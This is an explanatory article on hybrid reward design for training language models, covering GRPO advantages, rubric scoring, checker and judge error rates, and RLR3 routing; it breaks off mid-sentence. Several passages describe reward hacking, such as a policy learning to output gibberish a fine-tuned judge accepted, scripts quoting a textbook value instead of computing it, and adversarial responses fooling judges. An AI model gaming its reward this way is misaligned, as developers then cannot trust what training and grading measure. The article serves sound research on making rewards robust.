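# Hybrid rewards: combining programmatic checks with model judgment on partly verifiable tasks

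## What is a hybrid reward and which tasks call for one?

A hybrid reward is a score for a language model's output that comes partly from a program and partly from another model. The program, or checker, applies fixed rules, for example by comparing a number with a known answer, running tests or repeating a simulation. The other model, or judge, grades what no fixed rule captures, such as whether a method suited the data. A formula combines the two results into one number, which developers use to train a language model or to compare finished ones. Research papers often call both components "verifiers", which makes it easy to lose track of which one did the grading.

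A laboratory analysis task shows why programmatic checks and model judgment are useful together. A language model receives a file of counts from a radiation detector, recorded at intervals while a sample decays. It has to write a script, calculate the half-life (the time in which half of the radioactive atoms decay) and explain its method. A program can test whether the script runs, whether the answer has a unit of time, and whether the value is within, for example, two percent of the accepted one. A model judge has to assess whether a single exponential curve was the right one to fit, given that detectors also pick up background radiation, whether it was right to discard three odd readings, and whether the closing paragraph follows from the fit, because there is no good rule for deciding these questions.

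Much of science is also only partly verifiable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, ranks kinds of verification in eight tiers. Proof assistants, which check every step of a formal proof, rank highest, followed by executable tests and simulators, and a model's own judgment ranks lowest. Theorem proving has a check that is both free and sound, but according to the survey almost no other research domain does. The half-life task spans several tiers.

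### How a score trains a language model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, something scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and each complete output is called a rollout. Training requires only a way to tell better outputs from worse ones, so nobody has to supply a perfect answer for the model to imitate.

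Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* that a grading mistake in a benchmark only adds noise to the scores of a fixed set of answers, while a systematic mistake during training gives the policy an incentive to exploit it. The policy can then raise its reward without doing the task any better, which researchers call reward hacking.

A common method for training on such scores is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to the Chinese lab DeepSeek. The trainer samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt, often 8 or 16, scores each one and compares it with the rest of its group. The result is the rollout's advantage:

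Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. If one rollout in eight is right, and the reward is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The right rollout then has an advantage of about +2.65, and each wrong one has about −0.38.

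If all eight attempts are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy gets no learning signal. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derived the exact update for right-or-wrong rewards. With k correct attempts in a group of G, the update points from the wrong attempts toward the right ones, and its size scales with √(k(G − k)) / G. That factor is largest when half the attempts are correct and zero when all or none are.

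Unanimous groups are common, and producing their rollouts still takes computer time. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts is unanimous with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For a problem it solves one time in twenty, about 66% of groups of eight are unanimous. Bay and Yearick put the share at 44% across the 215,608 problems of Big-Math, a mathematics dataset with measured solve rates.

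One remedy is to discard groups whose rewards are all equal and keep sampling until the batch is full. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and university partners, includes this step, and adding it to the rest of the recipe raised the trained model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50. But discarding groups doesn't help the policy learn from problems it always fails, which are arguably the ones it most needs to learn from. A graded score might help, because if eight wrong attempts differ in how sound their methods were and a judge can rank them, their rewards are no longer equal. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) designed the mixed reward in *Hybrid Reinforcement* partly for this case.

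Dividing by σ can amplify noise in the judge's scores. Adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves the advantages unchanged. Four rollouts with judge scores of 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90 therefore get the same advantages as four with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, even though the 0.01 gap may be only noise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a related bias for right-or-wrong rewards, where questions on which nearly all the rollouts agree have a small σ and so produce larger advantages. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the method, drops the division and uses only the difference from the mean.

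### Checkable rewards and rubrics

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, lists three advantages of checkers. They return the same score every time, they take almost no resources to run, and their computation is known, so the trainer can reason about where they push the policy. The book advises making a task checkable if at all possible.

Some researchers change the questions themselves to follow that advice. *DAPO* uses whole-number answers because programs that read mathematical formulas make mistakes. Where an answer had the form (a + √b)/c, a language model rewrote the question to ask for a + b + c. This works for competition mathematics, but it is hard to see how a whole number could represent a sensible treatment of outliers.

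For what remains, the usual tool is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that someone (often another language model) writes for one particular prompt. The judge decides for each criterion whether the output meets it. No single paper invented this. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, describes a slow transition in which the instructions for model judges grew more and more detailed. The standard way to turn the verdicts into a reward, which Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, take from the medical benchmark HealthBench, is a weighted sum divided by the total positive weight:

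R = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ max(wⱼ, 0)

The weight of criterion j is wⱼ, and vⱼ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. A negative weight marks a fault, so an output that meets that criterion loses points. Negative weights count in the numerator but not in the denominator, so the reward can fall below 0 but cannot exceed 1. In HealthBench, a criterion is worth from −10 to +10 points, and a single conversation can have a negative score. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the benchmark clips only the average over all conversations to the range from 0 to 1.

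A rubric for the half-life task might give 4 points for a suitable decay model, 4 for a justified handling of outliers and 2 for a conclusion that follows from the fit, with −1 for quoting more digits than the data support. The positive weights add up to 10, so the total is divided by 10. An output that earns all the positive points but quotes too many digits scores 9/10, or 0.9. One that picks a suitable model but drops readings without giving a reason and draws a conclusion that goes beyond the fit scores 0.4.

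The formula allows a program, instead of a judge, to supply any vⱼ it can compute. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that with a single criterion and an exact-match test, the formula reduces to an ordinary checkable reward. A hybrid reward can therefore be one rubric with some criteria scored by code, or two separate scores combined only at the end.

### Which tasks are semi-verifiable

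In a semi-verifiable task, a program can check some aspects of the output, but others need judgment. Neither this term nor its near-synonym "partially verifiable" is settled.

Yu and colleagues come closest to the definition above. They train models to answer questions about images, where a program can often check the final answer exactly but the intermediate observations and reasoning steps also need supervision. They propose assessing whether each criterion is verifiable, rather than the task as a whole. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) also write about partially verifiable tasks, by which they mean prompts with several requirements, of which a response may satisfy only some, or prompts with no single reference answer. They use a language model to score the entire checklist. Plesner and colleagues use "semi-verifiable" for training in which a judge's rubric verdicts completely replace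 the program's checks. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) applies the word to domains of open-ended questions, including philosophy.

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses the term differently, to describe a dataset in which each mathematics problem is one of two kinds. Some problems have reference answers that a symbolic algebra program can match, and others have answers, such as a whole logical statement about all real numbers, that it cannot match reliably.

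A finding about "semi-verifiable rewards" may involve no programmatic check. For example, Plesner and colleagues report that inexpensive judges often train a policy nearly as well as the best judge they tried, but they used medical, legal and financial questions graded entirely by judges. Their result is evidence about the judge's part of a hybrid reward, but it doesn't show what happens when a checker supplies the other part.

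On the narrower definition, a task calls for a hybrid reward when a program can check something important about the output, but passing that check is only weak evidence that the rest is sound. In the half-life task, a program can check the number, but a policy could get it right because two errors cancelled, or because it recognized the isotope and quoted the textbook value without fitting anything. If a policy could almost never reach the correct number without a sound method, the judge would add little besides noise and extra compute.

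### Four attempts at the half-life

Suppose the policy produces four rollouts for the half-life task. The checker returns 1 if the script runs and both the value and the units are right, and 0 otherwise. The judge applies the rubric above. The last two columns of the table show the GRPO advantages from using each score alone.

| Rollout | Checker | Judge | Advantage, checker alone | Advantage, judge alone |
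|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.4 | +1.00 | −0.65 |
| B | 1 | 0.9 | +1.00 | +0.97 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | −1.00 | +0.97 |
| D | 0 | 0.2 | −1.00 | −1.30 |

With the checker alone, A and B get the same reward, although A threw out readings without a reason. Training on this signal rewards a policy for getting the correct number, whether or not it analysed the data properly. With the judge alone, B and C get the same score, and the update makes A less likely even though A has the correct half-life.

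Almost everyone would agree that B is the best of the four and D the worst. Ranking A against C is harder. Rollout C could be careful work with a slip in the last line or a fluent account of careless work, and we can't tell which from the two scores. Much of the difference between hybrid rewards is in how they score A and C.

### From human preferences to mixed schemes

Rewards based on judgment came into use before the turn to checkable ones. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) trained an agent on a reward learned from people's comparisons of short stretches of its behavior. Developers later applied the idea to language models as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators pick the better of two responses, a reward model learns to predict their picks, and the language model is trained to score well on the reward model. Wolfe lists the drawbacks: the method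 needs many comparisons, a single preference label lumps every aspect of quality together, and the reward model can learn to favor length or formatting over quality.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaced the learned reward model with a rule. *DAPO*, a typical example, gives a reward of +1 if the final answer is equivalent to the reference and −1 if it is not. It uses this rule because reward models tend to invite reward hacking. This approach drove much of the progress in mathematics and coding, but it limited that progress to tasks whose answers a rule can check.

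An early attempt to put the two sources back together came in February 2025. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, started from a preference-trained reward model and added signals of correctness:

r = λp + Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ

The preference score is p, each aᵢ is the score from one "verification agent", and λ and the wᵢ are weights, which the team all set to 1. A language model reads the instruction and selects which agents to call. One agent compares the factual claims in two responses. The other picks out hard constraints, such as a length limit, writes a Python script to check each one, and runs it.

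When asked to pick the better of two responses, the version built on GPT-4o mini was right 72.5% of the time, averaged over three benchmarks, compared with 56.5% for the preference model alone. Each agent helped on different material. Without the constraint scripts, accuracy on the instruction-following benchmark fell from 75.5% to 60.4%. Without the factuality agent, accuracy on RM-Bench, where many of the losing responses contain factual errors, fell from 73.1% to 54.0%.

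Peng and colleagues call both signals verifiable, but only the constraint scripts are strictly checkers, and even those are written by a language model. The factuality agent is a model judge that relies on its training or on a search engine. The team used the combined score to select responses and build training pairs, but did not test it in a live reinforcement learning run.

Later schemes divide the work in different ways. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), a model writes code only for requirements that a program can verify exactly, and leaves the rest to a judge. *SciIF* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, and *SearchArt* (2026), which trains search agents, apply rules first and call a judge when the rules cannot settle the matter. SciIF's rules cover numerical values, units and dimensions. In these two systems the judge evaluates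 the same thing the checker could not settle, whereas in the half-life task it evaluates something different.

Two other schemes from 2026 are closer to the half-life case. For data-analysis agents, *VeriGraph* (2026) combines feedback from running the code with a judge's verdicts on each step of inference and on the outcome. Its rollouts take roughly 1.3 times the resources needed when only outcomes are scored. *Cowork-Gym* (2026) builds simulated work tasks in which code inspects the final files and the record of the agent's actions, while a judge assesses meaning and procedure. The total is a sum of these results with normalized weights, but breaking a "red-line" rule caps it, however good the rest of the work is.

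## Which parts of an answer should a program check and which should a model judge?

Programs and model judges tend to make opposite mistakes. A program that matches answers against a reference rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it often rejects a right one written in an unexpected form. A judge usually accepts more of those right answers, but also more wrong ones. The choice of grader for each part of an answer therefore affects which grading mistakes the policy learns from.

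### How often each one is wrong

Tao and colleagues measured the trade-off on 250 mathematics problems that are awkward to grade. Half have answers in complicated formats, and a small language model almost never solves the other half. Three language models answered every problem, giving 750 responses. The team graded these with three checkers, two from the open-source training library verl and one from the Math-Verify package. They also used a language model trained to compare answers and AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model that gives each response a continuous score. They tried four thresholds for turning that score into a verdict.

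Recall is the share of correct responses that a method accepts, and precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct. The false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the method accepts. The last column of the table is recall minus the false positive rate.

| Method | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker, verl (strict) | 10.1% | 97.5% | 0.3% | 9.8 |
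| Checker, verl (flexible) | 68.4% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 68.4 |
| Checker, Math-Verify | 38.6% | 96.1% | 1.6% | 37.0 |
| Trained answer matcher | 49.5% | 89.3% | 6.3% | 43.2 |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 67.7% | 46.4% | 45.3 |
| Reward model, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 72.7% | 33.5% | 50.7 |
| Reward model, threshold 5 | 73.8% | 76.6% | 23.9% | 49.9 |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 78.5% | 18.1% | 44.3 |

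These rates imply that about 387 of the 750 responses were correct. The flexible verl checker rejected about 122 of them and accepted no wrong ones. At its loosest threshold, the reward model rejected about 32 correct responses but accepted about 168 wrong ones. With the threshold raised to 7, it rejected more correct responses than the flexible checker and still accepted almost a fifth of the wrong ones.

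The last column matters because of a simple result about random errors, which Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, use to organize a survey of 58 studies. Let r* be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, let ρ⁺ be the false positive rate and let ρ⁻ be the false negative rate, which is 1 minus recall. If errors depend on nothing else, the expected reward is

E[r | r*] = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r*

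Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant ρ⁺. Errors then multiply the gap in expected reward between right and wrong responses by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, which equals recall minus the false positive rate. By this measure, the flexible checker gives a clearer signal than the reward model does at any of the four thresholds, even on problems chosen because they are hard to check. This comparison is only a rough guide to training, because a trainer would normally use the reward model's raw score instead of a yes-or-no verdict.

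A checker's errors are seldom random in practice, and when they are systematic, their direction matters too. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers and deliberately introduced errors into an exact checker. In one run, the checker rejected correct answers written in a common format. The policy stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as with the original checker. In another run, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy gave, so the answers within most groups received identical rewards and learning stalled at a lower level. The experiments cover only arithmetic, but they suggest that a loose tolerance can do more lasting damage than an overly strict format rule.

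Whether a component mostly accepts wrong responses or mostly rejects correct ones can depend on the responses it is tested on. Gupta and Joshi cite a second test of AceMath-7B-RM, in which the wrong responses were artificially corrupted ones. In that test, the model accepted only 2.0% of the wrong responses and rejected 39.2% of the correct ones, the reverse of its behavior in the comparison above. Developers therefore need to measure error rates on responses like those their own policy produces.

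### Why answer matching misses right answers

An answer checker works in stages, and a correct answer can fail at any of them. The checker in *Omni-R1* (2026), which trains models to reason with images and text, looks for a marker such as "Final Answer:", takes the text after it and strips out stray spaces, punctuation and stock phrases. It then compares the result with the reference answer, first as numbers if both can be read that way, then as mathematical expressions, and then as plain text. A few special rules cover cases such as multiple-choice letters.

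In examples from Tao and colleagues, the strict verl checker rejected "f(x) = 2x" because the response had put it in a box, and Math-Verify rejected a list of ten integers because the response had split it into two groups and changed the order. OpenAI's o3 model, acting as a judge, accepted both answers, but it also accepted a list of solutions that was only partly correct.

Scientific answers are harder to check with rules because they include units and technical names. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", which a typical rule treats as different. On four mathematics datasets, the checkers they tested had precision above 99% and average recall of 86%, but recall fell below 60% on general science questions. Recall also fell as the models answering the questions got stronger, since the problems that only strong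 models solve tend to have more complicated answers.

Many of the misses have trivial causes. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that provably keep their meaning and ran four checkers on the results. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For Math-Verify in its default configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and even a full stop at the end of an expression could cause one. Policies don't produce all these rewrites equally often, so the percentages don't predict how many correct answers a training run would lose. A developer should probably fix the text cleaning before adding a model judge to recheck rejected answers.

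Xin also found a mistake in the other direction. One checker allowed a relative error of 0.0001, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more. That tolerance is harmless for a half-life in seconds but wrong for a count of patients, so a single setting for a whole dataset will work badly for some questions.

### What tests and simulators leave untested

When the output is a program, a checker can run it. Unit tests compare its results with expected ones on selected inputs, so they miss any bug those inputs don't trigger. Gupta and Joshi report that measured pass rates on the coding benchmark HumanEval fell by up to 28.9% when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold.

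Gaps in a test suite don't always harm training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares training runs on the same programming problems, some with the original tests and some with a much larger set. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the policy did about equally well on new problems either way. Most of the faulty programs that passed the original tests contained ordinary bugs, which the policy had also written before training, and their share did not grow. The policy was small (1.5 billion parameters) and trained for 400 steps, so a stronger policy, or one trained for longer, might still learn to exploit the gaps.

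Added tests can also reject correct answers. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected a patch known to be correct. Even for a formal proof, the proof checker Lean guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement, and no program checks whether that statement expresses the intended problem.

In the natural sciences, a simulator often replaces tests. *SciDesignBench* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model to propose designs, using a simulator to score them. Success rose from 42% to 59% on fitting drug molecules to proteins, where the simulator uses physics. It rose from 30% to 41% on drug properties, where the simulator is a predictor fitted to data. The paper treats exact simulators as trustworthy rewards but warns that a policy could exploit a fitted predictor's weaknesses, although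 this didn't happen in these runs.

A fitted simulator can be accurate on recorded data and still make wrong predictions for a policy trained inside it. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), simulators learned from 10,000 recorded rows of a robot walking without falling, so they had no examples of failure to learn from. They predicted new recordings well. But for policies trained inside them, they predicted falls in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes, while the same policies fell in all 80 test episodes outside the learned model.

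Accurate physics does not guarantee a sound task. *NeutronGym* (2026), in which agents design neutron instruments, computes rewards by ray tracing, which it notes cannot hallucinate. Four of its task designs nevertheless failed probes that involved no language model, so high scores on those tasks would not have been evidence of skill. *Bridging Language and Physics* (2026) uses language models to design flexible robots. Some designs that performed well in simulation could not be built, because the simulation made idealized assumptions. A person or model judge still has to assess whether the simulated conditions are the relevant ones.

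### Models trained to compare answers

Some models only judge whether a response's final answer matches a reference. They can recognize that 180 minutes is 3 hours without a rule for it. In the comparison by Tao and colleagues, the trained answer matcher's precision fell between that of the checkers and that of the reward model, but it had lower recall than either the flexible checker or the reward model.

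Huang and colleagues ran the checker first and sent only the responses it rejected to a small general-purpose model. The trained policy's average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3, and training took 25.7% longer. They then fine-tuned the small model for the task. Its precision on the rejected responses rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62, but the policy trained with it scored only 55.6. After about 450 iterations, the policy had learned to output a lone bracket or gibberish, which the fine-tuned model accepted. In their tests, a matcher that gives a verdict without first writing out any reasoning did not have this problem.

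*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares Math-Verify with 13 models on 168 cases, then reports training runs. A strong model mattered most where the answers were hard to verify by rule. Elsewhere the benefit can be small. Gupta and Joshi mention a matcher that was far more accurate than Math-Verify on fixed tests but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. It therefore makes sense to check answers with code first and, if they are formulas, lists or names, to have a matcher recheck the ones the code rejects.

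A matcher still needs a reference answer, and a question such as whether to discard three odd readings has none.

### Routing one criterion at a time

Yu and colleagues built the most fully worked-out scheme for dividing the work, Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards, or RLR3. They designed it for vision-language tasks, such as questions about charts, diagrams and documents. Each criterion of the rubric goes either to code or to a judge:

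1. Before training, several strong language models each draft a rubric for the question. Another pass merges the drafts and keeps the criteria that most of them share. Every criterion gets a weight from 1 to 3 and a label, "essential" or "additional". If code can check it, it also gets the name of a checking function and a target value.
2. During training, a language model called the extractor reads the policy's response and copies out the value that it states. The extractor never receives the target.
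3. Code compares the extracted value with the target. The available functions handle text, mathematical expressions, times, lists, and points or boxes in an image. If the response states no value, the extractor returns an empty one.
4. For the remaining criteria, the same language model acts as a judge. It compares the response with a written reference and gives 0, 0.5 or 1.

Code checks about 61% of the criteria in the team's test data. Neither the extractor nor the judge is given the image, because a model with access to it might work out the answer itself and credit the response with something it never stated.

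A rubric writer could get around this division by turning an opinion into a yes-or-no value. Yu and colleagues give the example of a criterion that the response correctly describes a man's red hat and his position beside a bicycle. A model could answer "true", and code could confirm that "true" equals "true", but the code would not have checked the model's judgment of the description, which is the hard part. Hiding the target from the model would not help, because the target of such a criterion is nearly always "true" and the model can guess it. RLR3 therefore forbids this construction and lets code check only values that the response contains, not verdicts that the extractor produces.

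Some checking functions return graded scores, and a text with one typo and a text with ten can both score above 0.9. RLR3 therefore stretches the scores on each criterion within a group of rollouts. If all the scores reach a threshold τ, RLR3 spreads them from 0.5 to 1. If none exceeds τ, it spreads them from 0 to 0.5, so no rollout gets full credit when the whole group failed. Otherwise it spreads them from 0 to 1. For any τ up to 0.91, raw scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.91 become 1, 0.75 and 0.5.

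The reward for a rollout is a weighted sum of the stretched scores sₖ, multiplied by two switches:

R = m_content · m_format · Σₖ wₖsₖ

The content switch is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria earn only partial credit. Extra detail therefore cannot make up for a failed essential criterion. The format switch is 0 if the response repeats itself endlessly or mixes languages. Stretching the scores can set the content switch to 0 even for a nearly perfect response. Suppose a rubric has two essential criteria with graded scores, and a response gets the 0.95 from the example above on both. Stretching turns each score into 0.75, which counts as partial credit, so the response's reward is 0.

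### Results and audit of RLR3

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open vision-language model, on three data mixtures. They compared RLR3 with training on checkers alone, averaging the scores over 15 benchmarks. Before training, the model averaged 73.5.

| Training data | Checkers only | RLR3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 | +1.3 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 | +1.7 |
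| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 | +0.8 |

The margin on OpenMMR is the largest by the paper's own figures, although its discussion calls it the smallest. Some individual benchmark scores were higher and others lower. With OpenMMR, the score on We-Math was 74.3 instead of 67.3, while with DeepVision the score on DynaMath was 76.4 instead of 80.0. For each run, the team reported the saved version of the model with the best average on these same benchmarks, which probably makes all the figures slightly too high but treats both methods alike.

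Over 1,000 steps of checker-only training, many benchmark scores rose early and then leveled off or fell. With RLR3, scores usually held steady or kept rising for longer, though they still fluctuated from one saved version of the model to the next.

These gains don't show that routing helped, because RLR3 also has more criteria than the checker-only reward and adds the stretching, the switches and a specially trained judge. A rubric scored entirely by the judge might have done as well. The evidence for routing comes from a separate audit of the reward, in which the team altered one part at a time.

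The audit used 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 abnormal ones that should have earned little credit. Of the abnormal responses, 250 never gave a final answer, 250 were off-topic, 250 were plausible but wrong, and 250 used tricks that the team had found to fool the model. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary responses, followed by false positive rates on the abnormal ones.

| Setup | Ordinary accuracy | No final answer | Off-topic | Plausible but wrong | Adversarial |
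|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLR3 | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Image shown | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Targets revealed | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No checker | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Removing the checker raised the false positive rate from 11.5% to 15.1% on responses without a final answer and from 18.0% to 21.2% on adversarial responses. Accuracy on ordinary responses stayed essentially unchanged, so a developer who tested only on those would have missed the checker's benefit. Revealing the targets to the extractor did about as much damage as removing the checker, so the comparison in code protects the reward only if the extractor has to find the value in the response.

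In one of the paper's examples, the question asks which part of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam. The response describes the process at length and mentions a "main heat exchange vessel", but never names the boiler. The extractor finds no answer, so the code gives 0. The judge gives full credit because it decides the description fits a boiler.

Using code did not make the reward safe. On the adversarial responses, RLR3 wrongly credited 21.4% of the criteria checked by code, compared with 13.7% of those scored by the judge. The two sets of criteria differ, so this doesn't show that judges are safer. But the code still depends on a language model to supply the value it checks, and that model can supply the right answer when a response mentions it but then selects another. The audit used a fixed set of responses, so it doesn't measure how quickly a policy would learn to exploit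 such errors in training.

In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), the judge does both kinds of checking. It runs Python to check mechanical constraints and reasons about criteria that depend on meaning. This avoids a fixed library of checking functions, but a judge that misunderstands a constraint can run the wrong check. In *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026), Tian, Li and colleagues divide the work by type of output. Code recomputes structured results, usually to within 0.0001, and a judge grades free-form documents against a rubric in which every criterion must pass. Code graded all fifteen tasks in their reported tests, so the judge remains untested.

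### Routing the half-life task

The half-life task needs finer routing than Tian and colleagues' scheme provides, because one response contains a script, a number and an argument. Going through the rubric criterion by criterion shows that code can check more of it than one might expect.

| Part of the response | Route | Method |
|---|---|---|
| The script runs | Code | Run it in isolation |
| Value and unit | Code | Extract both without the target, convert to seconds, compare within 2% |
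| The number comes from the data | Code | Run the script on simulated counts with a different half-life |
| Number of digits | Code | Compare the digits quoted with the uncertainty of the fit |
| Choice of decay model | Code and judge | Simulate a strong background; judge the reasons given |
| Discarded readings | Judge | Assess the justification; code can count the readings dropped |
| Conclusion | Judge | Compare the claims with the fit |

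The test in the third row is meant to catch scripts that print a textbook half-life instead of calculating it from the data. Such a script will give the same answer when run on simulated data with a different half-life.

The numerical check can catch some wrong choices of decay model, so that choice isn't left to the judge alone. Suppose the sample produces 1,000 counts per interval at the start, and background radiation adds 50. After three half-lives the detector records 125 + 50 = 175 counts. The sample's own counts have fallen by a factor of 8, but the total has fallen by a factor of only 6. A policy that ignores the background will calculate a half-life from these two readings that is 3 / log₂ 6 ≈ 1.16 times the true one, and this 16% error fails the 2% check. With a background of only 1 count, the error is about 0.3% and the response passes, although ignoring the background does little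 harm in that case.

Code can check the discarded readings only if the task supplies a rule for excluding them. If a developer instead asked a model whether the response justified its exclusions and had code compare the reply with "yes", the result would still be the model's opinion. Tian and colleagues give the agent a document that fixes choices which would otherwise be open, such as whether a baseline is 235 or 240. If the half-life task came with a rule for excluding outliers, code could verify that the policy had followed it. But the task would then no longer test whether the policy can choose a sensible rule for itself, which may be the skill the developer wanted to train.

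The lesson from RLR3 about hidden information probably also applies to the criteria left to the judge. The judge can assess the treatment of outliers without the accepted half-life, and being told that the final number is right might make it grade the method more leniently.

Deciding which criteria to label essential matters as much as deciding whether a program or a model checks them. In the earlier example with four rollouts, if RLR3's content switch is applied with only the value and its unit labeled essential, C and D get 0 for their wrong numbers, while A keeps some reward despite dropping readings without a reason. If the treatment of outliers is also essential, A gets 0 too and only B earns a reward. B's advantage is then +1.73 and the other three each get −0.58, so training pushes the policy away from C as strongly as from D, even though the judge rated C's method as highly as B's.

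## What happens when checker and judge scores are added together?

The simplest way to build a hybrid reward is to multiply each score by a fixed weight and add the results. The table shows this sum for the four half-life rollouts, with weights of 0.3 for the checker and 0.7 for the judge.

| Rollout | Checker | Judge | Weighted sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.4 | 0.30 + 0.28 = 0.58 | +0.04 |
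| B | 1 | 0.9 | 0.30 + 0.63 = 0.93 | +1.28 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | 0 + 0.63 = 0.63 | +0.21 |
| D | 0 | 0.2 | 0 + 0.14 = 0.14 | −1.52 |

The group's mean reward is 0.57. Rollout C has the wrong half-life but scores higher than A, which has the right one, and C's advantage is six times A's. Because C scores above the mean, training makes it more likely.

A higher weight on the checker reverses the ranking. If the checker's weight is w and the judge's is 1 − w, A beats C when

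w + 0.4(1 − w) > 0.9(1 − w)

which simplifies to w > 1/3. But C stays above the group's mean until w reaches 0.375. With a weight of 0.35, A ranks above C and the update still makes C more likely.

If the judge scores a wrong answer higher than a right one by d, the right answer still gets the higher combined score when the checker weight w > d / (1 + d). Because d can't exceed 1, a checker weight above one half guarantees that every answer the checker accepts outranks every answer it rejects. The judge then only ranks answers that got the same verdict, which amounts to a lexicographic ordering. That works well if the checker is reliable. In the tests by Tao and colleagues, though, even the best checker rejected almost a third of the correct answers, and with a checker weight above one half, no judge score could raise one of those above an accepted answer.

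### Can a failed answer be reinforced?

Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, ran into trouble with a summed reward while training a 4-billion-parameter model to write software tools. Each output contains a Python function and a schema, which is a structured description that a model reads in order to call the function. An early version of their system, SMITH, used the reward

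r = r_format + r_eval + 0.5 · r_judge

The format score is at most 1 and comes from a program that tests whether the schema and the code agree on names and parameters. The evaluation score is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly with the tool. The judge's score runs from −0.5 to 1.

The reward rose for five training steps. Then the share of outputs that failed the format check jumped from 2.6% to 23.9%, and rose to 28.6% one step later. In most of the failures at the first jump, the schema named a function that wasn't in the code.

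Tam and colleagues drew a lesson about what they call a gradient leak. An output that fails the format check gets 0 for both format and evaluation, but if the judge gives it 0.4, its total is still 0.2. They warn that any positive reward for such an output pushes the policy toward broken outputs.

That warning is too strong, because GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean. A total of 0.2 reinforces the output only if the mean is below 0.2. The paper's derivation includes this condition (the judge's score must be more than twice the group mean), but its general advice leaves it out. In the run that collapsed, the mean reward at each step was between 1.36 and 2.12, and a failed output could get at most 0.5 from the judge. In a typical group, a failed output would therefore have had a clearly negative advantage, and the judge's partial credit would only have reduced the penalty.

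The leak matters when nearly every output in a group fails. Suppose all eight outputs are broken, and the judge gives one of them 0.4 and the others 0.1. The totals are 0.2 and 0.05, and the favored output gets an advantage of +2.65, exactly what a lone correct answer would get. The judge was supposed to help in this case by supplying a signal where the checker gives none. Whether the update helps or hurts depends on whether the favored output is closer to a working tool than the others.

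The leak probably didn't cause SMITH's collapse, since outputs that failed the format check never reached the judge. Tam and colleagues think the judge had rewarded passing outputs for having many helper functions, and that the policy took this style further until its code no longer included the function named in the schema. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from seven steps of one run.

They recommend a gate, which gives no judge credit to outputs that fail the check. The final version of SMITH also passes the judge's score to the trainer as a separate reward with its own coefficient. Without the judge, accuracy on types of puzzle the model had not trained on fell from 78.3% to 67.8%.

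### Why a weight is not the same as influence

A reward component affects training only if its scores differ within a group. If all four half-life rollouts passed the checker, GRPO's normalization would cancel both the checker's contribution and the judge's weight, so weighting the judge at 0.01 would produce the same advantages as weighting it at 0.7.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived how strongly each component correlates with the advantage in a large group:

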